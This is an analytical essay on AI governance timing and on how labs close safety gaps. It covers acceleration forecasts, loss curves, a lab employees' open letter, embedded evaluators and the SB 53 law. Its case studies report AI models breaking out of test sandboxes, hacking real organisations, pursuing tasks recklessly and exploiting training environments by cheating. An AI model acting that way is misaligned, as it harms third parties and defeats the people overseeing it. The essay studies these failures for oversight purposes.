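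Even after the update, the group's methods gave different dates. Its full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. A simple extrapolation of AI company staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. A governance organisation that believed the first date would have to set aside all its other work immediately, but would still have time to hire and train someone if it believed the second.

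Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, draws weaker conclusions from the same report in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson thinks it is strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in the computing power used for training. This counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without extra computing power, but it doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace. The timing of automation affects when the crunch comes, and any continued acceleration afterwards affects how short it will be.

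Another possible explanation for the speed-up is the shift to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general ability began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to these models. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), that was mostly a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reasoning later. If so, AI's help with research was not the main cause, and there is less reason to expect another acceleration.

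An outsider can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's own researchers had seen everything, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both groups were very unsure how to put it together.

### What a loss curve can tell an outsider

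Seventeen days after METR's report, OpenAI released a signal that looked more precise. A language model first learns by predicting text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. Its "loss", often expressed as perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use loss to set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

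The figures cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is about seven times as fast.

There is again an ordinary explanation for what looks alarming. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and may then have fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw doesn't insist on this explanation, but thinks any alternative has to be more convincing. If it is right, the curve shows OpenAI catching up with where it should have been, and the period of fast progress will end.

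In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports Toby Ord's more basic worry that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

Capability can also rise a lot with little change in loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, but GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by attempting problems and getting feedback. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability, so anyone tracking only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

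In 2026 the disagreement was reversed: the loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend while two indexes of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, describes a METR research note of December 5 that tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. A group that relied only on loss would have missed the change in 2024, while the capability indexes alone would have shown little unusual in 2026.

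Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who responded to the curve by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. So even with a perfectly measured curve, a group couldn't predict when a model will be able to break into a bank or run a research team. The group could see that the pace has changed, which is a good reason to bring next year's spending forward, but it couldn't use the curve to choose which week to act.

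Timing is probably the worst problem for outsiders. The fitted break in OpenAI's curve falls in February 2026, but OpenAI published the data nine months later, on November 22. The AI Futures Project made its August forecast without that data. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies rarely share this kind of data, and he answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Both disclosures are valuable, but outside groups can't plan around a signal that a company may release nine months late or not at all.

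### Who can reach a deployment that few people know about

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while staff tested it and strengthened their controls. The passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) gives no date for the decision. This is the kind of deployment that might matter most, and most people outside Anthropic heard about it too late to offer advice.

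The company's own staff are better placed. In late July 2026, frontier lab employees signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow, or "pace", frontier AI. It began with 1,224 signatures and soon had more than 1,300. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* contains the full text. The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They call for an international effort, but don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

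In an early count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, against 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. Kaplan, Pachocki and Amodei signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI employees were conspicuously missing.

This statement is the closest thing to a fire alarm so far. More than a thousand insiders said publicly that they were worried, about a week after news that an internal OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who agreed with them no longer had to feel foolish, which counts against Yudkowsky's prediction that there would be no such alarm. But the signatories agreed only that the building needs a fire exit, not that it was time to leave.

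Nate Soares criticised the letter on roughly these grounds. He called it decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it still played down the danger. If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks" because readers could take it to mean fixing models that sometimes hack other companies, while some signatories meant preventing the end of humanity.

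Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but defends it, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. Other critics saw any groundwork for an international agreement as a step towards tyranny, or suspected the companies of protecting their profits. The fear of tyranny has some basis, since a system that can slow every AI company would give whoever controls it a great deal of power, and the letter doesn't specify who that would be.

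Even people as powerful as Amodei and Pachocki needed to write to the government, because they have access to decisions at their own companies but can't control their rivals. A small outside group may know a lot about treaties or competition law, but it usually doesn't know what is happening inside the companies. Jason Wolfe, who signed the letter and works at OpenAI, asked for more openness about training and internal deployment, because the public can't make democratic decisions about things it doesn't know about. Another OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, expected antitrust problems if companies tried to agree on a slowdown. An outside lawyer could work on that question without access to company secrets.

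Outsiders can also gain access gradually. METR got deep access to Anthropic, partly by accepting the company's right to redact its report. It now knows more than almost any other outsider but can't share much of it. That arrangement suits a group that wants to influence the company, but not one that wants to inform the public. Kokotajlo took a different route, testifying to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, according to the AI Futures Project.

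Job candidates may have more influence than they realise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. However, this influence builds over several rounds of hiring, so it can't do much about a deployment that is days away.

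### How much can happen in two weeks

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thinks AI companies and political institutions are about as badly matched in speed as the hobbits and Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. The hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a wise old tree who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

| Process | How long it takes | Who can use the time |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the EU's AI Act | Over three years | Governments, companies and campaigners |
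| US government access to a new model before its limited release | Up to 30 days | Officials, if the company takes part |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | At least six weeks | Mainly Anthropic's staff |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days | Mainly Anthropic's staff |
| Four model releases by Google, autumn 2026 | Seven weeks, or about 12 days each | Anyone, but only after each release |

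*The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives the figure for the AI Act and adds that the law will be difficult to amend. The testing company Artificial Analysis counted Google's four models. At that rate, a company would release about 90 models while the EU passed one law. That exaggerates how fast the technology changes, because at least two of the four were versions of Gemini 4, but officials may still have to check each model.

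If a legislature had started work on a law like the AI Act on the day of the AI Futures Project's November update and moved at the EU's pace, it would finish in late 2029, about two years after the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher. To matter in their scenario, a new rule would have to be much simpler or already drafted.

Companies can choose to slow down, but this may give outsiders less time than the announcements suggest. In his November essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. One company's delay can have such a small effect because its rivals carry on and its own smaller-scale research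 continues.

So Anthropic's safety staff get six extra weeks to work on the next model, while the rest of the world gets perhaps a few extra days. The six weeks could still be useful if the staff use them well. Amodei also hopes that other companies will follow, and an industry-wide delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by much more.

The estimate for the training delay doesn't apply to the 14-day wait, which works differently. In what Anthropic describes as an experiment, the company will wait two weeks after a new frontier model is ready before using it for capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. Older models can presumably keep helping in the meantime. The wait gives staff a chance to notice problems before the new model is used to develop its successors.

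An outside group could use those two weeks only if it knew when they began. Even then, it would only have time to send a memo it had mostly written already, or to call someone who knew its work.

Amodei wants the government to have more of this time. He says he prefers pausing training to other ways of slowing AI development because pauses give companies an incentive to build safer technology. He suggested that Congress could let the government's testing centre decide when a pause is warranted. Officials could then set the length of the pause to suit the problem they had found, rather than work within whatever time a company offered.

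### When everyone else notices too

If one group recognises a crunch period, others probably will too, and whether this helps the group depends on what it is trying to do. Suppose 20 groups send proposals to a minister's office in an ordinary month and the office reads 10, so each group has a one in two chance of being read. In the crunch, 400 groups send proposals and the office hires more staff and reads 100, so the chance falls to one in four. But the minister can now do things that were politically impossible before. If an accepted proposal achieves more than twice as much as it would have in an ordinary month, each group is still better off.

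These numbers are invented, and the office might not hire anyone. If it still read only 10 proposals, the chance would fall to one in forty, and an accepted proposal would need to achieve 20 times as much.

Extra people help more when a decision depends on how many people support it. In July, a single employee asking for the option of a slowdown would have achieved very little, but a letter signed by over a thousand employees persuaded two companies to endorse the idea. Signing was worthwhile for each of them because so many others signed. Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic about the future, largely because of the letter.

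Influence within such a crowd is very uneven, though. The people who chose the wording decided what everyone else would ask for, and the thousandth signature changed almost nothing. The drafters also had to leave out anything that would put too many people off, which is why Soares's "emerging risks" is so vague. A small group will therefore usually have more influence if it helps write the text than if it only signs, and it has to get involved before most people have joined.

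The group could also look for work that others are neglecting. In a crisis, most people will probably argue about whether to stop a model, and few will have read the competition law that affects whether companies may agree to stop together. If the group already has a good answer to that question, its work will become more valuable, because many more people will need it.

### An illustration with numbers

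Suppose effort in a crunch period is worth *m* times as much as the same effort now. The group has probability *r* of recognising the crunch in time and, if it does, probability *a* of having access to somebody who can act. If effort now is worth 1, the same effort saved for the crunch has an expected value of *r* × *a* × *m*, so saving it is better only if that product is greater than 1.

If *m* = 5, *r* = 0.5 and the group has a 30% chance of access, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.75, and the group should act now. With a 50% chance, waiting is worth 1.25, and the group should save its effort for the crunch. The break-even point is 40%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for AI governance. Still, someone could accept that the crunch is five times as valuable as an ordinary month and be right not to wait for it.

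The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Speed.** The group may recognise the crunch and know the right person but finish too late. If it has only a 60% chance of finishing in time, 1.25 falls to 0.75.
- **Whether the crunch happens.** If there is a 30% chance that no short period turns out to be decisive, 1.25 falls to about 0.88.
- **False alarms.** A group that treats every worrying graph as the crunch will rarely miss the real one, but it may have spent its reserves by then.
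- **Leftover money.** The model counts effort as worthless if the group misses its chance. Money that it hasn't spent may still be useful later, which makes waiting look better.
- **Crowding.** The value of *m* depends on how many others turn up and on whether the group's work competes with theirs.

The biggest omission is that *a*, the chance of access, depends on what the group does beforehand. Suppose the group spends a fifth of its budget now on getting to know the right people, and this raises *a* from 30% to 60%. The remaining four-fifths is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.2, compared with 1 for spending everything now and 0.75 for simply waiting. If the same spending raised *a* only to 40%, the plan would be worth 0.8, and the group would do better to spend the whole budget on ordinary work now.

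A group can save money for a crunch period, but it can't save a researcher's time, because the researcher will spend the year on something whether or not a crunch comes. For a group with three staff and few savings, waiting means spending this year making contacts, writing drafts and practising for a decision that may never come.

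## Whether a gap closes once someone points it out

A group that can't reach a company during a crunch may still be able to point out a problem at a calmer time. Whether that helps depends on whether the company has missed the problem, has assigned no one to fix it, or prefers to leave it alone. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 provide a rough test of the blind-spot argument.

### An internet connection nobody had checked

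Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how well it can hack. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a secret hidden on the computers of an invented company. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards to see its full ability, so the exercise is safe only if the model can't reach any real computers. Irregular, a testing company with offices in Israel and the United States, builds these exercises for several leading developers.

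Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the model could reach the internet in some of Irregular's exercises. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it couldn't. Claude models got into real systems belonging to three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed. This happened in 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic checked, which helps to explain why nobody had seen it.

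People acted quickly once they looked. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It found the three incidents on July 24 and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that by August 7 Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tested.

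This is roughly what the blind-spot argument predicts, except that no outsider had pointed out the open connection. Anthropic checked because a rival had admitted to something similar, which fits Katja Grace's guess that people get most of their ideas about what to do from watching others.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's staff found it in August, when they were gathering transcripts (records of what a model did) to share with METR and came across a set they had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The problem had gone unnoticed for about six months, and Anthropic found part of it only because it was preparing to share transcripts with outsiders.

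It's unclear whether nobody knew about this gap or nobody was responsible for it. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that some exercises need controlled internet access to be realistic, and that the company usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run a set of tests. Each company may have assumed that the other was keeping track of the connection. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy earlier in the year, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its security work overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. The need for a check was already known. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that it was a matter of "basic control measures".

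An outsider might therefore have found the gap just by asking which company confirmed that the network was closed, but somebody would still have had to take on the job of confirming it. Anthropic's new rules, published 39 days after it began searching, give that job to partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. These partners must confirm before every evaluation that the network is set up correctly, tell the model what it may and may not do, and watch the runs as they happen.

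### One supplier and four developers

Other developers had incidents in Irregular's exercises too. Irregular told OpenAI about one on July 29, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on August 4. CTV News reported a similar admission from Meta that week. In September, The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) described three Google cases from May.

Irregular presents these as one underlying issue. Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause is not the same as a single incident. For the blind-spot argument, it seems best to count one mistake by a supplier and four developers that hadn't caught it. The four failures to check are the more interesting evidence, since these are rich companies with large security teams.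 But the failures aren't independent, because each developer probably asks fewer questions of a supplier that its rivals already trust.

That makes shared suppliers a promising place for a small group to look, because one repair can protect several developers at once.

One organisation may miss a warning that another has received. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a cybersecurity test on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. An OpenAI model also took two actions that AISI had not authorised. AISI's monitoring detected the activity on July 28, and staff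 contained it within about an hour. A spokesperson later told The Record that no harm had occurred.

AISI knew about the internet connection but overlooked what the models would do with it. OpenAI's disclosure was about models escaping from a sealed environment, so people running a deliberately open test may not have thought it applied to them. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default.

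### Problems that people know about but can't yet fix

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September, it had concluded instead that its models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It had already described milder forms of both faults in earlier models, so it had mainly missed their severity. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

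Anthropic could stop the tests within a day, but it doesn't yet know how to make a model behave reliably when it finds an open connection. The company already knows about this problem, wants to solve it and has people working on it, so another reminder from an outsider would add little. A research grant might help, and so might a slower release schedule that gave the researchers more time.

Warnings can also pile up faster than people can deal with them, so a new one from outside, such as an email from a think tank, would have to wait. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing new training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged faulty ones, including tasks that a model could complete by cheating. Anthropic found that human reviewers then dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed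 in use longer than they should have. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair.

### Three months before Australia knew

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

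The three months matter more here than the breach. If OpenAI's staff didn't know what the agent had done, the company needed better monitoring. If they knew in June, either nobody had the job of telling Australia or somebody preferred to wait. We can't tell from the dates which explanation is right.

The delay was unusual. Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had affected three days after finding the incidents, and AISI told OpenAI about its test within a week. On August 4, OpenAI promised clearer procedures for notifying people about incidents in outside tests. That promise covered a different kind of incident, but it suggests that people at OpenAI had seen the general problem before Australia heard anything.

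A legal duty to tell the affected government about a breach within a few days would help if notification was nobody's job or if the company was reluctant to do it. It wouldn't help if the company hadn't detected the breach.

### What the law now requires for internal use

Kwon and Casper's concern about laws that overlook internal use is practical. Anthropic's most capable model was available only in-house on July 15, 2026, the date that the company's August risk report covers.

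California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. New York's RAISE Act, which follows California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027.

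SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, while RAISE allows 72 hours. SB 53's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It probably didn't cover the incidents in Irregular's exercises, which injured nobody. A more efficient model could fall below the law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a weakness it shares with SB 1047. The law requires companies to assess the risks of internal use, but it doesn't give officials a general power to stop that use.

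Outside experts clearly influenced SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice, and State Senator Scott Wiener drew on their report when he expanded SB 53. It's less clear who deserves credit for the duties on internal use. Early versions of the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. *AI Behind Closed Doors* came out in April 2025, and the governor signed the bill, with those duties included, that September. The timing is consistent with the paper having influenced the law, but METR had made a similar argument in January, and legislators may have heard it from several people.

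If research did prompt these provisions, California took about five months to act on a gap that Congress has left open. Outsiders can't easily check how well the provisions work, because the summaries of internal risk go to state officials and are exempt from California's public records law.

### METR's reviews and Anthropic's response

METR has been reviewing the risk reports in which Anthropic makes its case for how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version, and published both its original review and an updated one.

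The August report fared somewhat better. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the catastrophic risk from misaligned models low. The reviewers attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

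Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic already knew about these examples because they were in its internal report, so only outsiders were missing the information. METR could tell the public that the monitoring looked weaker, but not exactly why.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The company also gave METR more information. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, reviewers had extensive non-public data and the private version of the report. They again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed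 the early-warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic responded to criticism of its monitoring by letting METR publish the criticism and look more closely. That is a good response, but it doesn't fix the monitoring. To show that the monitoring had been fixed, METR or someone else would have to test it again and find that it would probably catch a dangerous model.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

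An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with much the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer have a team of them, and committed Anthropic to it. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. The six companies that signed the White House agreement later that month promised outside auditors or evaluators, a weaker commitment because an auditor might see only what the company chooses to show.

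Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it started giving METR this access on October 15. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gives them less access than Altman pledged. Amodei now wants legislation on frontier AI to include embedded evaluators.

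An embedded evaluator can find blind spots without knowing in advance which document to request, because they can come across a problem by chance, as a new employee might. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model just before release miss both the risks from its earlier use inside the company and the procedures around it, such as whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Apollo has been seeking this role itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but the test-environment incidents support its case. Irregular's open connection was a fault in the procedures, and examining the finished models wouldn't have revealed it.

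Access alone may not achieve much. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators also need enough resources and that their findings need to influence the company's decisions. Six people are a small team for a company that had 481 million transcripts to search.

Independence is a harder problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that weaker ties would disqualify a financial auditor. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but it is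 harder to write such rules for friendships.

The comparison with banks also makes the arrangement look better than it is. A bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers and can't be removed by the bank, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

Anthropic can still redact METR's reports, but the newer terms let METR disclose whether Anthropic has done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. This stops a heavily redacted report from looking complete, though readers still can't judge the missing evidence for themselves.

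These limits matter less when Anthropic simply hasn't noticed a problem. A friendly evaluator with no power can informally tell the right person, and close ties may even help. The limits matter more when the company knows about the problem and prefers to leave it, because the evaluator's main leverage is then the threat of telling the public or a regulator, and the arrangement is weakest in that situation.

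### What the announcements leave out

Most of these cases became public because somebody fixed a problem and then wrote about it, which makes repair look more common than it is. For example, if companies knew of 100 gaps, fixed 50, and announced 80% of the repaired ones and 10% of the others, the public would hear about 40 repaired gaps and 5 unrepaired ones. Companies would appear to fix almost 90% of the gaps they know about, when they had fixed half.

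Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, but Google's cases became public only on September 18, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google in its headline of having "kept it quiet for months". Google had made sure that the three affected organisations knew, so it seems to have been more willing to tell them than the public. Irregular waited for its customers to disclose their incidents before publishing its own account, which gave no total number of incidents. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," Woodward told The Record. AISI, by contrast, had stated how many incidents it found and when it detected them.

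Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists lapses from Anthropic's August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic disclosed many of them voluntarily, but readers can't tell whether it left out anything worse.

The public record is also biased in the other direction. If a researcher emails a company about a careless setting and an engineer changes it that afternoon, the public will hardly ever hear of it, yet quick, private repairs like that would be the best evidence for working on blind spots. The record therefore probably underrepresents both the easiest successes and the worst failures.

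With that caution, the cases sort roughly as follows. The second column is this report's judgement.

| Gap | Why it was there | Who raised it | How long repair took | Who outside checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open connection in Irregular's exercises | Unknown, and probably nobody's job to check | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face | Tests stopped the same day, new rules in under six weeks | METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents |
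| AISI's open test | Known connection, underestimated danger | AISI's own monitoring | About an hour to contain it | AISI promised an independent review |
| Late notice to Australia | Nobody's job, reluctance or poor monitoring | Unclear | About three months until the government knew | The Australian government, after the fact |
| Internal use missing from the law | Probably an inherited assumption at first | Researchers, among others | About five months in California, still open in Congress | State officials |
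| Weak evidence that Anthropic's models are safe | Known, and hard to fix | METR | Still open | METR |

Lack of knowledge best explains the first two cases, although in the first a reminder would have worked only if someone had then taken responsibility. Lack of incentives best explains why Google and Irregular were slow to go public, and perhaps why Australia was notified late. The gap in the law may have begun as an oversight, but by late 2026 members of Congress have had many chances to hear about it, so those who still leave it open probably have other reasons.

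### A fairer comparison

A better study would start with a list of problems instead of repairs. Embedded evaluators could record every problem they find, immediately write down why they think it exists, and check three months later whether each one has been fixed. That would remove most of the bias, but it wouldn't show whether pointing a problem out made any difference, because the company might have found it anyway.

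To test whether pointing out a problem gets it fixed, the evaluators could report a random half of the minor problems immediately and the other half after three months. If, before the second report, the company had fixed most of the first half and few of the second, it had mainly lacked knowledge of the problems. If it had fixed few of either, something else had kept it from fixing them. If it had fixed most of both, it didn't need the evaluators' help with these problems. The evaluators could then persuade the company to name a person responsible for a random half of the remaining problems. If that half was fixed much faster than the rest, the obstacle had been that nobody was responsible for fixing them.

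Nobody should withhold a serious warning for the sake of an experiment, so this would work only for small problems. Companies may treat large ones differently, and the closest thing so far to a fair test of that is the events of July. Four rival developers learned within days of each other that the same supplier had left the same kind of gap. A complete record of what each did over the next two months, including whom it told and when, would show how much companies with the same information differ in what they are willing to do about it.
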